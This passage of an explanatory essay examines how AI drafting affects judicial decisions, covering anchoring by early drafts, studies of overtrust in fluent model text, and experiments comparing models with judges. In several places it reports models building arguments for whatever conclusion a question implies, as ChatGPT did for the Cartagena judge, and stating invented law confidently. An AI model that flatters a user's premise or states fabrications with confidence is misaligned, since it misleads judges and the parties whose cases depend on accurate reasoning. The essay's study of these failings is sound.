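The Cartagena ruling was upheld because the judge had reached his decision before drafting it, while the Cali judge was taken off her case because she appeared to have decided early. These outcomes are consistent because the Cartagena judge was deciding an appeal and already had the insurer's arguments, whereas the defence in Cali had yet to make its closing argument. Deciding before drafting is a good rule only once the parties have finished presenting their arguments.

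A draft written before the decision may anchor it by pulling the judge towards whatever she read first. The Cali judge's explanation shows how this could happen. If she had added the defence's closing argument to the draft, the text would already have contained a verdict and an 18-year sentence. It would have been easier to write another paragraph rejecting the argument than to accept it and discard the draft. She would also have read a tidy analysis of the child's testimony, supporting conviction, before hearing the defence's answer to it.

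A draft written after the decision can't have caused it, but may only justify it after the fact. The Cartagena judge asked ChatGPT questions that invited agreement, got it, and added a wrong statute to a ruling that was sound without it. This did little harm because the ruling included his own reasons and he had labelled the chatbot's text. If he had instead decided without writing down his reasons and published only a polished justification from ChatGPT, the draft would still have followed the decision, but the insurer couldn't have seen the reasons that actually persuaded him. He also wouldn't have tested those reasons by trying to write them down.

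Courts also need a way to establish the timing. The Constitutional Court had to rely on a ruling's layout and the judge's own word, and the defence in Cali learned of the draft only because of an uploading mistake. A dated memorandum like the one in *Anderson*, which the judge saves before opening the tool, would be better evidence than either.

### The objection that judges have always drafted early

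Judges and their staff prepared drafts early long before AI, and busy courts could hardly work otherwise. The Cali trial had been running for a year, and a clerk who writes up each witness's testimony soon after the hearing will probably be more accurate than one who waits. US law clerks often recommend a result in a memo before the judges hear oral argument, and some California trial courts publish a tentative ruling before the hearing. Most experienced judges form a provisional view before a trial ends, so it would be impractical to disqualify judges for having one.

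The objection is right that courts can prepare in advance, but the Cali draft differs from a Californian tentative ruling. Both sides receive a tentative ruling and can challenge it at the hearing. The Cali draft was not presented as provisional, and the prosecution and defence were not supposed to see it. The Cali defendant was also entitled to the presumption of innocence, which does not apply in civil cases. Staff can save most of the same time by preparing the procedural history, the transcripts and the applicable law, while leaving the assessment of the evidence and the result blank until the closing arguments are over.

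The Supreme Court panel did not clearly say whether early drafting would have been wrong if nobody had found out. It repeatedly relied on the accused and his lawyer having seen the document, and it placed the fault at the point when the office adopted its views and accidentally released them. A court could respond by storing its drafts more securely, which would protect appearances but leave the judge just as exposed to anchoring by an early draft.

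AI makes the old practice of drafting a ruling before the trial ends riskier, because a complete draft now takes little work. When a clerk needed days to write a full assessment of the testimony, there was some reason to wait until the judge knew which way the case would go. A chatbot can write one in a minute, at any stage of the trial. It could also write an equally polished case for acquittal, and having both drafts would be fairer to the accused, but Colombia's guidelines forbid staff to use AI to assess the evidence for either.

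## Experiments on why fluent text is believed

An early draft does more harm when the judge reading it finds it harder to reject. Researchers have tested parts of Gultekin-Várkonyi's argument that persuasive text discourages scrutiny, mostly on members of the public and law students. No published study appears to have given sitting judges AI-drafted rulings with planted errors and counted how many they caught, so conclusions about judges are partly inferred from studies of other readers.

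### How polish comes to stand for accuracy

A reader who can't check every claim in a document has to guess how careful its writer was. Clean, well-organised prose suggests that someone revised it. A long explanation suggests that someone looked into the question, and a confident tone suggests that the writer found the answer. These guesses are sensible when a person wrote the document, because confused writers leave signs of confusion in the text and unsure writers hedge, if only to avoid blame later.

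The same signs are much less informative when a language model wrote the text. The software can produce a tidy paragraph about an invented precedent as easily as about a real one, and it has no career to protect by hedging. Readers still rely on these signs because they work for most human writing.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they should. Developers train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after its answer, so the most likely continuation is text that supports the answer. The researchers tested neither idea, but Schlegel describes something similar to the second in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*. He warns fellow judges that if a question implies a conclusion,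 the tool tends to build an argument for it, as ChatGPT mostly did for the Cartagena judge. That can strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

### Telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can judge a model's accuracy from its prose. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the model was right.

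The researchers compared the readers' estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see. They scored each set of ratings by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the readers' estimates scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers through the text.

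Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, but that result is less secure. The researchers picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time would have guessed too high however the answers were written. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which is the more important failure for a judge checking a draft.

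The study also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them spot errors. Across all three models, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving only the answer and how sure the model was. Steyvers and colleagues compare this with research on scientific peer review, in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length added no information.

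Models now make fewer mistakes on questions like these than GPT-3.5 did, but that doesn't mean readers have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain. Rarer errors may even be harder to catch, because someone who has checked fifty correct citations has less reason to check the next one.

### Legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested legal text on people without legal training. They wrote 18 short questions about British traffic, planning and property law and collected answers from GPT-4o and from three practising or academic lawyers. In the first experiment, 100 people living in the UK read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each one.

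The half of the participants who did not know who had written each answer rated the model's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74, a medium-sized effect of 0.55 standard deviations. In a repeat with 78 new people, the gap was smaller but in the same direction (7.08 against 6.82, or 0.37 standard deviations). In a third experiment, 110 people tried to identify the source of each answer. They scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

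The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, compared with 170) and harder to read by a standard formula, so these results don't fit the idea that people trust whatever is longest and easiest to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken complexity for quality, or preferred the model's decisive tone to the lawyers' caution. Steyvers and colleagues compared long and short explanations from the same model, whereas these texts differed in many ways at once, so length may have mattered less than tone. Fluency here seems to mean sounding like an expert, which legal prose can do even when it is hard to follow.

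One of the questions shows how careful wording can make a lawyer's answer seem weak. A person asked about a ticket their father had received under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". No British statute has that name. The model repeated the name and explained what the supposed section prohibits. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and answered on that basis. A worried client might hear only doubt in "I presume", though another lawyer would recognise it as a correction.

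The study shows a preference for the model's text but not necessarily overtrust, because nobody graded the advice for accuracy. The lawyers also worked unpaid on one-paragraph summaries, which is not how they normally advise clients. The preference is modest, at half a point or less on a nine-point scale.

When participants knew who had written each answer, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.12 (7.42 for the model and 7.30 for the lawyers), too small to distinguish from chance. It shrank because the lawyers' ratings rose, not because the model's fell. Labelling the advice as written by AI therefore did not make people more cautious about it. Disclosure may also fail to make readers of court rulings more cautious, although the participants in this experiment were not parties to a case.

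### Starting from a finished draft

Someone given a draft ruling mostly asks whether its sentences are right, while someone starting from a blank page has to ask what the ruling should cover. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, divides the errors in AI-assisted legal documents into two kinds. Errors of commission, such as fabrications or misquoted sources, are in the text, and a reviewer can check them against the record. Errors of omission are missing authorities or facts. Williams writes that "nothing in the output points to what is absent", so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

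Chambers therefore can't rely on reviewing a draft line by line. A clerk could confirm every sentence of a summary without noticing that it omits the most important letter in the file. Williams reports that a New York judge has identified a similar problem in AI-generated filings, which ignore binding appeal court decisions. He also points out that existing studies measure how often particular legal tools fail but not how easily people detect the failures.

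In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than bad citations. One described asking a commercial legal tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the defender read the case and found that the answer misstated it. People can only report the errors they eventually noticed, so interviews probably understate the problem.

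A draft may also anchor the judge's decision. Experiments have found anchoring in judges, at least for numbers. A Thomson Reuters article about AI and judging describes a well-known study of 167 US federal magistrate judges. In one problem, the judges decided what damages they would award a badly injured accident victim. Some first had to rule on a plainly groundless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000. They awarded an average of about $882,000, compared with about $1.25 million among judges who had not seen the motion.

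Even a number unrelated to the case can influence a sentence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites a 2006 German experiment on anchoring in which legal professionals rolled dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. The researchers had secretly loaded the dice. Participants chose about eight months after a high roll and about five after a low one. A judge has far more reason to take seriously a figure in a draft, such as the sentence in the Cali conviction, than a number rolled on dice.

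It is less certain that reasons anchor a judge the way numbers do. A judge can't easily work out the right number of months for a sentence, but can follow an argument and find a flaw in it. However, a judge who rejects a draft's argument has to write a new one. Settling the point would require measuring how often judges depart from an AI draft's outcome when they start from that draft, a clerk's draft or a blank page, and nobody appears to have done this.

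### Law students and an AI system's real mistakes

The most realistic test of legal reviewers so far concerns default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued never responds. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests for them a year in debt cases, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on average checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI assistant for this work and tested it with 66 law students.

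After 80 minutes of training, the students each reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They decided whether each file met seven requirements, such as proof of when the debtor last paid. Half of the reviews were done by students who also saw the assistant's recommendation, a short explanation and the passages it relied on, highlighted in the original documents. The study used mistakes the assistant actually made rather than planted ones, which avoids the risk of making artificial errors too obvious.

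Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time. To measure overtrust, Worledge and colleagues looked at the items the assistant got wrong. Students caught most of these mistakes, but on most requirements they accepted a few on items that unaided reviewers had judged correctly. The gains from following good recommendations outweighed this loss.

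The students coped better with AI errors than the participants in the Steyvers study, probably because they could check the AI's claims. Each recommendation concerned a narrow fact, and they could click through to the page that was supposed to prove it. The software first picked out possible quotations, then a program confirmed that they were in the file, and the model wrote its explanation only after that. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations can increase overtrust, while explanations that let users check the evidence can reduce it. Their trial can't show how much the quotations helped, because no group used the assistant without them.

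Students still often overlooked missing evidence. A plaintiff who has bought a debt must document every previous owner since the original lender gave up on collecting it, so a reviewer has to notice any gap in the chain. Students missed half of these gaps with or without the assistant. Each group's reviews included only six, too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits Williams's distinction.

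Overtrust should be worse with a draft ruling than with this checklist. The checklist told students what to look for, but a judge has to remember what the draft ought to contain. A ruling also includes judgments that no highlighted passage can prove, such as why one witness was more believable than another.

### Reducing overtrust, and what it costs

Simply telling judges to distrust AI would cause other errors. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%, so a lawyer who always overruled the model on this task would have done worse than one who always deferred to it. But the models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal and right only about 60% of the time when the parties had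 agreed to something unusual. Readers need to know when to be suspicious, and in this example they should be most suspicious when the deal looks odd.

Stated uncertainty can help readers judge when to trust a model's answer. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin some explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", and readers' confidence dropped accordingly. The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The method takes little effort, though it required prompting the model twice. It did not improve the participants' own answers, because they didn't know enough to correct the model. A judge who sees a warning can at least look up the point.

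There are two obstacles to using this for rulings. The internal probability applies to a short answer, and there is no equally simple number for twenty pages of reasons. A model may also give outdated law with high confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law and found that they did well on settled contract principles but poorly on a statute amended in 2018, where the paper's "High-Confidence Error Rate" reached 31.7%. A warning based on the model's own confidence would often fail to appear in such cases.

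Evidence from outside law supports making people decide before they see an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment that Steyvers and colleagues cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make choices about the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to commit to an answer first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a court that imposed such a procedure should expect complaints. In theory, deciding first adds no time for a judge, who has to decide anyway, but it adds a lot if chambers had hoped the draft would save someone from reading the file.

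A trial at the University of Minnesota complicates the advice to bring AI in late. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, four law professors divided about 100 second- and third-year students into two groups. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other used it only as a final editor. The early users did better on later work, even after the researchers took the AI away, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors. The interview also covers the risks of revising with AI.

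So using AI early does not always stop people from thinking, and asking a model to polish a finished analysis is not necessarily safe. But the reported results cover how well students performed legal tasks, not how many false statements they accepted. An AI overview may help someone learn unfamiliar law, but an AI draft of a decision may still bias the person who has to make it. The law school's summary, Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026), recommends AI for well-defined tasks whose output a lawyer can assess independently.

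Having to justify one's work can also help. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students working with a computer aid in a simulated cockpit showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. For a judge, the equivalent would be explaining how each important claim in a draft was checked. That takes time in proportion to the length of the draft, and clerks may resent it as a sign of distrust. A general signature is quicker, but it shows only that someone took responsibility. Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed fabrications even though his or her firm's written policy required independent verification.

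Warnings and bad experiences may also have some effect. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* includes a survey of 380 Indian law students, in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. The paper attributes this to their having been misled, but the causation could equally run the other way, because students who check more often will find more fabrications. The survey also relies on students' own reports of how often they check, which are a poor substitute for observing them.

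### From volunteers and students to judges

Judges know more law than the people in these experiments, which should help them notice a misstated rule but won't protect them against a false statement about the case file. In the Steyvers study, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it. This is only weak evidence about judges, because self-rated knowledge of school subjects is very different from legal expertise. A better reason for concern is that expert readers often check a claim by asking whether it is plausible, and the fabrications in the Mississippi restraining order would have passed that test.

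Law students are also an imperfect substitute for judges. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment that researchers ran first on judges and then on students. The students were more likely to follow precedent and less swayed by a sympathetic defendant, and the researchers concluded that students should not stand in for judges in studies of judicial decisions. That warning applies most strongly to deciding the outcome of a case. Checking whether a quotation appears in a document is more mechanical, so the Los Angeles results may carry over better to the court, especially as it is considering giving this work to law clerks.

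Accountability should make judges more careful than anonymous volunteers, because judges sign their rulings and a fabrication can lead to public embarrassment and a reversal. But this pressure only works if the judge expects someone to notice. In a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that imposing accountability from outside made no difference to the pilots' reliance on automation. Pilots who already felt personally responsible for how they worked with the system were more likely to double-check it. If judges are similar, new signature requirements will mostly affect those who were already careful.

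Heavy workloads, however, probably increase overtrust. The students in the default-judgment study had up to ten minutes for work that court staff do in four, and Worledge and colleagues did not test overtrust at the court's pace. A study from the University of Wollongong in Australia suggests that caution also fades in ordinary use, as people who start out wary gradually come to trust polished responses. The researchers call this "verification drift". The Law Society Journal, reporting on the study, adds that checking is mentally demanding and can take more time than the AI saves.

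Overloaded people miss errors without AI too. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment. The Los Angeles court had granted all 92. An assistant that occasionally misleads its users could still leave defendants better off than four minutes of unaided reading, provided that the court doesn't respond by reducing the reading time.

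### The trial with Pakistani judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half of Pakistan's total, though it was not designed to measure overtrust. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches a database of Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the assistant with training in using it, 180 to receive it with a general course on law and technology, and 182 to take only the general course.

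The specific training was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges learned about the risk of invented citations and practised checking answers against the sources. They then used JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising than judges who took the general course, and less for open-ended legal questions, where errors are more likely and harder to check. This suggests that nine hours of teaching can steer judges towards safer uses.

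The training also made these judges use the assistant much more. They each sent about 212 more prompts than judges without it, while judges with access but only general training sent about 25 more. With so many more prompts, a smaller share of risky questions can still mean more of them in total. Across both groups with access, about a fifth of prompts asked JudgeGPT to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little input from the judge.

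The researchers found no sign that quality suffered. Courts with more trained judges closed more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise. They also had a GPT model compare rulings the same judge wrote before and after the training, without labels showing which came first. The model rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and specific training, and in about 42% for judges without the assistant. Two Pakistani lawyers who reviewed a sample agreed with the model's ratings about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

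None of these measures counts fabrications or misstated evidence. Parties can appeal over an invented precedent only if they notice it, and it's too early to know how many of the appeals will succeed. The quality comparison looked at clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. A fluent ruling can score well on all of these even if it cites a case that doesn't exist, so the comparison may be open to the same mistake human readers made in the other experiments. Mehmood and colleagues have already collected about 4,000 rulings from participating judges, from before and after the training. Lawyers could check the citations in a sample of these rulings and count the false ones.

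## Models tested as judges: the Posner and Saran experiments

Courts that allow AI drafting usually assume that a judge's review improves the draft. If a model applies the law more reliably than the judge does, the review could make the ruling worse. The best argument against requiring human control starts from this possibility and depends as much on how people judge cases as on how models do.

### Why someone might prefer a model

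Two people with the same case should get the same result from any judge, but often they don't. *Man and machine* cites studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied enormously from judge to judge, even though courts assigned the cases at random. Judges also seem to use simpler tests than they claim. US federal courts say they weigh up to thirteen factors to decide whether a trademark will confuse consumers, but only two appear to matter.

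The most striking evidence comes from a 2018 bail study, in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on New York cases to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. Their simulations suggested that following its predictions could cut jailing by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Even a program trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it left out some of the inconsistency in individual rulings. Having a human judge does little to help a defendant who is jailed because of that inconsistency.

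Language models may also be more consistent than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence, and the models' sentences varied much less. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which evens out individual quirks but still reflects any bias that most judges share.

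### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, University of Chicago law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested whether a language model follows the law when a party's character favors the opposite ruling. They repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal based on a case from the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal. A military leader had supplied an allied force that killed civilians. The legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes without having "specifically directed" his help towards them.

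Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction by holding that specific direction was unnecessary, and others received one that supported reversal. The defendant either was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal. Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions of the case to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 25 times.

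When the precedent supported conviction, the judges upheld the conviction every time for the unrepentant defendant but only about 40% of the time for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of 50 runs, and the defendant's character made no measurable difference. Three judges wrote reasons that contradicted their result, which GPT-4o never did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so an appeal court that reviewed only the text, as Chubut's high court did, would not have detected its influence.

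*Judge AI* describes GPT-4o as applying precedent correctly, which is too generous. The paper's regression implies that when the precedent supported reversal, the model still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time. The human judges upheld it even more often, and the precedent was persuasive, not binding. But appeal courts uphold most decisions, and the model may have learned to expect that. A precedent matters most when it calls for an unusual result, such as reversal, and in those cases GPT-4o usually didn't follow it.

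It was also inconsistent. When the researchers later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 gave different results.

### A car accident and two states' laws

War-crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026) chose a routine problem for *Silicon Formalism*. They also used a newer model, GPT-5, to repeat an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges. In the experiment's case, a woman is severely injured in a car driven by her friend, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

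Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a clear rule: courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann treated this as the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied which state was the accident site and which was the friends' home, and whether the injured woman or the driver was more likeable.

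That produced eight versions, and GPT-5 answered each one 25 times. All 200 answers matched the result that Klerman and Spamann considered legally correct, compared with 52% of the judges' answers. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5's answers or the judges'. The breakdown below uses the figures that Posner and Saran report.

| Decision-maker | Followed Wyoming's rule | Followed South Dakota's standard | Overall |
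|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 10 of 13 (77%) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

GPT-4.1, an older model, chose the law of the friends' home state every time, whether or not the court's rule allowed it, and so was wrong half the time. A court that used such a model would repeat the same mistake in every similar case, whereas different judges at least make different mistakes.

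Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of runs and GPT-4o in 90%. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, and no published replication appears to have used a model released in 2026. A newer model couldn't beat a perfect score on this case, so a harder case would be more informative.

The judges did poorly mainly under South Dakota's standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has only one right answer. The standard lists several connections to consider, including where the injury happened, and the materials gave judges grounds for departing from the law of the shared home state. If those departures were legitimate, the gap between judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it looks. Only 13 judges were given the clear rule, too few for a reliable comparison.

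Many departures, however, were mistakes rather than wise discretion. Of the 26 judges who chose the "wrong" state in the South Dakota versions, 14 misapplied the test by looking at where the driver lived after moving away instead of where he lived at the time of the accident. The judges had 50 minutes and no law clerk, so judges in ordinary chambers might do better.

### Is following the rule the same as judging well?

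Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Legal scholars call strict rule-following "formalism". Legal realists argue that judges also respond to fairness and policy, and that this sometimes makes the law work better. On this view, a judge who bends a rule to avoid an unjust result may be doing the job properly.

The damages cap offers some support for this. Judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, though the law as the experimenters read it required the cap in 46%. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but two judges in the Wyoming versions openly invoked a "public policy exception" to avoid the cap. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real cap as unconstitutional. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the rules called for Kansas law.

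Posner also argues that GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as law students had when Spamann and Klöhn repeated the experiment on them. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Most people would not, but that doesn't show that the students decided this appeal badly. Inexperienced people can be worse at running a trial but better at applying one precedent to agreed facts. It is also hard to see why a war criminal's later remorse should determine whether his earlier help was a crime, although *Judge AI* concedes that a judge might treat it as evidence of the defendant's intent.

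The realist defence works better when judges are open about their reasons. Two judges named a public policy exception, which the losing side could challenge on appeal. Others were swayed by remorse but wrote only about precedent, so their rulings did not give the losing side the real reason to challenge.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to decide the remorseful defendant's appeal as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction every time, with reasons about the realities of modern warfare. A court that instructs a model to be more flexible may therefore get only a different justification for the same result. Posner and Saran think models learn the "official story" of judging from published opinions, in which judges present their decisions as following from the law.

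Posner wants people to keep deciding cases that could go either way. In the lecture, he said that a person should "flip the coin so we can argue about it" in such cases. *Judge AI* suggests that AI could make the first decision in low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

### What the experiments leave out

The model did not have to find facts in either experiment. In the car accident case, an earlier judge had already found them, and the war-crimes appeal came with a trial judgment and a statement of agreed facts. The hard question in Payalef's trial was whether to believe the police officer's identification or the three defence witnesses, and the Cali case depended heavily on a child's testimony. A perfect score on which state's law applies is very weak evidence that a model can decide whether to believe a witness.

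GPT-5 also received every relevant legal source, so it was less likely to invent one. It wrote a single paragraph of reasons. Wingate's clerk, by contrast, asked a chatbot to gather information for a long order. GPT-5's clean record in the experiment doesn't show that it would be safe for that task.

The large number of runs can also mislead. Posner and Saran acknowledge that 200 answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than the views of 200 judges. GPT-5 resolved eight versions of one dispute.

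Small changes in wording can also affect a model's decisions. GPT-5 still scored 100% after Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment, but GPT-4o was less stable. When they told it to consider sympathy, the precedent stopped affecting its decisions, though the defendant's character still made no difference. When they asked it to evaluate the trial court as a legal scholar, the defendant's character began to matter. Posner and Saran also cite a 2025 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked earlier models to pick the winner in hypothetical disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions, even with identical wording and randomness set to its minimum.

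A model might also have seen the original studies during training. GPT-5 could not identify the source of the car accident materials and several times wrongly credited them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. This is some evidence that it had not seen the studies, but a model can learn a pattern without being able to name its source.

### How a human check can lower accuracy

Suppose that a model picks the right winner in 95 of 100 cases and a judge reverses ten of its results. To keep accuracy at 95%, the judge has to catch all five errors, because the other five reversals turn right answers into wrong ones. If he catches only three, accuracy falls to 91%. Even a careful and well-meaning judge may lower accuracy because he can't tell which results are wrong.

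Experiments in other fields suggest that this is a common problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most work on generative models. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI.

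People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. In a bird identification task, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

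The pattern has continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 more recent papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. These averages cover very different tasks, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

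In a study of real bail judges, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than a risk-prediction program when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The working-paper version reports that the other 10% beat the program on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* reports that the better judges paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the weaker ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A blanket ban on overrides would therefore also stop the judges who improve on the program.

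Giving judges a program's advice doesn't necessarily improve their decisions either. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges without it.

### Checking a result and checking a citation

This evidence seriously challenges the idea that a judge's final say always protects the parties, but it is a much weaker argument against verification. When a judge changes the winner the model chose, the change helps only if his opinion is better than the model's. A clerk doesn't need to be a better lawyer than the model to correct a draft against the law reports and the complaint. She can find that *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* does not exist, or that eleven of the plaintiffs in the draft are missing from the complaint.

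She could still mistype a reference and delete a real case, but a second search will correct that. The risk of error is greater when she has to decide whether a real case supports the point, because if she reads it in a hurry, she may strike out an accurate description. Requiring her to identify the passage that contradicts the draft would make such errors less likely and easier for the judge to spot.

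Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Other differences between the experiments could explain this, but it suggests that a court might do better to have people check the claims that can be verified against a source than to ask them for a general second opinion on the whole draft.

A court would also need to know that a model is more accurate than judges in a given kind of case before letting it choose outcomes. Bail researchers can check whether released defendants came back to court. Arbel and Hoffman used hidden contract terms as a similar test, partly to respond to critics who say that legal meaning has no correct answers to check against. Researchers could do the same for checklist work such as default judgments. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for which witness to believe or how much to award for a scar. Even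 a model that passed such a test would face the separate objection that a court's legitimacy depends on a human having done the reasoning.

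## Whether judges must do their own reasoning: Pasquale's argument and surveys of the public

Some scholars would object to a model writing a ruling even if it never made a mistake. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, thinks that working through a case is part of a decision-maker's duty and that they may not hand that work to software. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) is mainly about government agencies but extends the argument to judges.

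### The duty to think

The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Officials who use state power against people owe them an account of why.
2. Giving an account takes more than producing a text that would justify the result. The official must have considered the person's actual arguments and connected the facts to the law.
3. A generative model predicts words and does not consider anyone's arguments.
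4. An official who signs generated reasons without doing that work has therefore not given an account, however good the reasons are.

Pasquale makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light, as long as people can promptly appeal to a human. *Judge AI* similarly suggests that software could decide minor disputes, subject to review by judges. But Pasquale thinks such cases are relatively rare.

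His main example is Nevada's plan for appeals over unemployment benefits. Google software analyses the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs the decision. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, though referees have 10 to 30 minutes for the review, according to an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. A referee who agrees only has to sign, while one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. Haste is risky because courts defer to the referee's findings, so a judge may be unable to correct a mistake that the referee approved.

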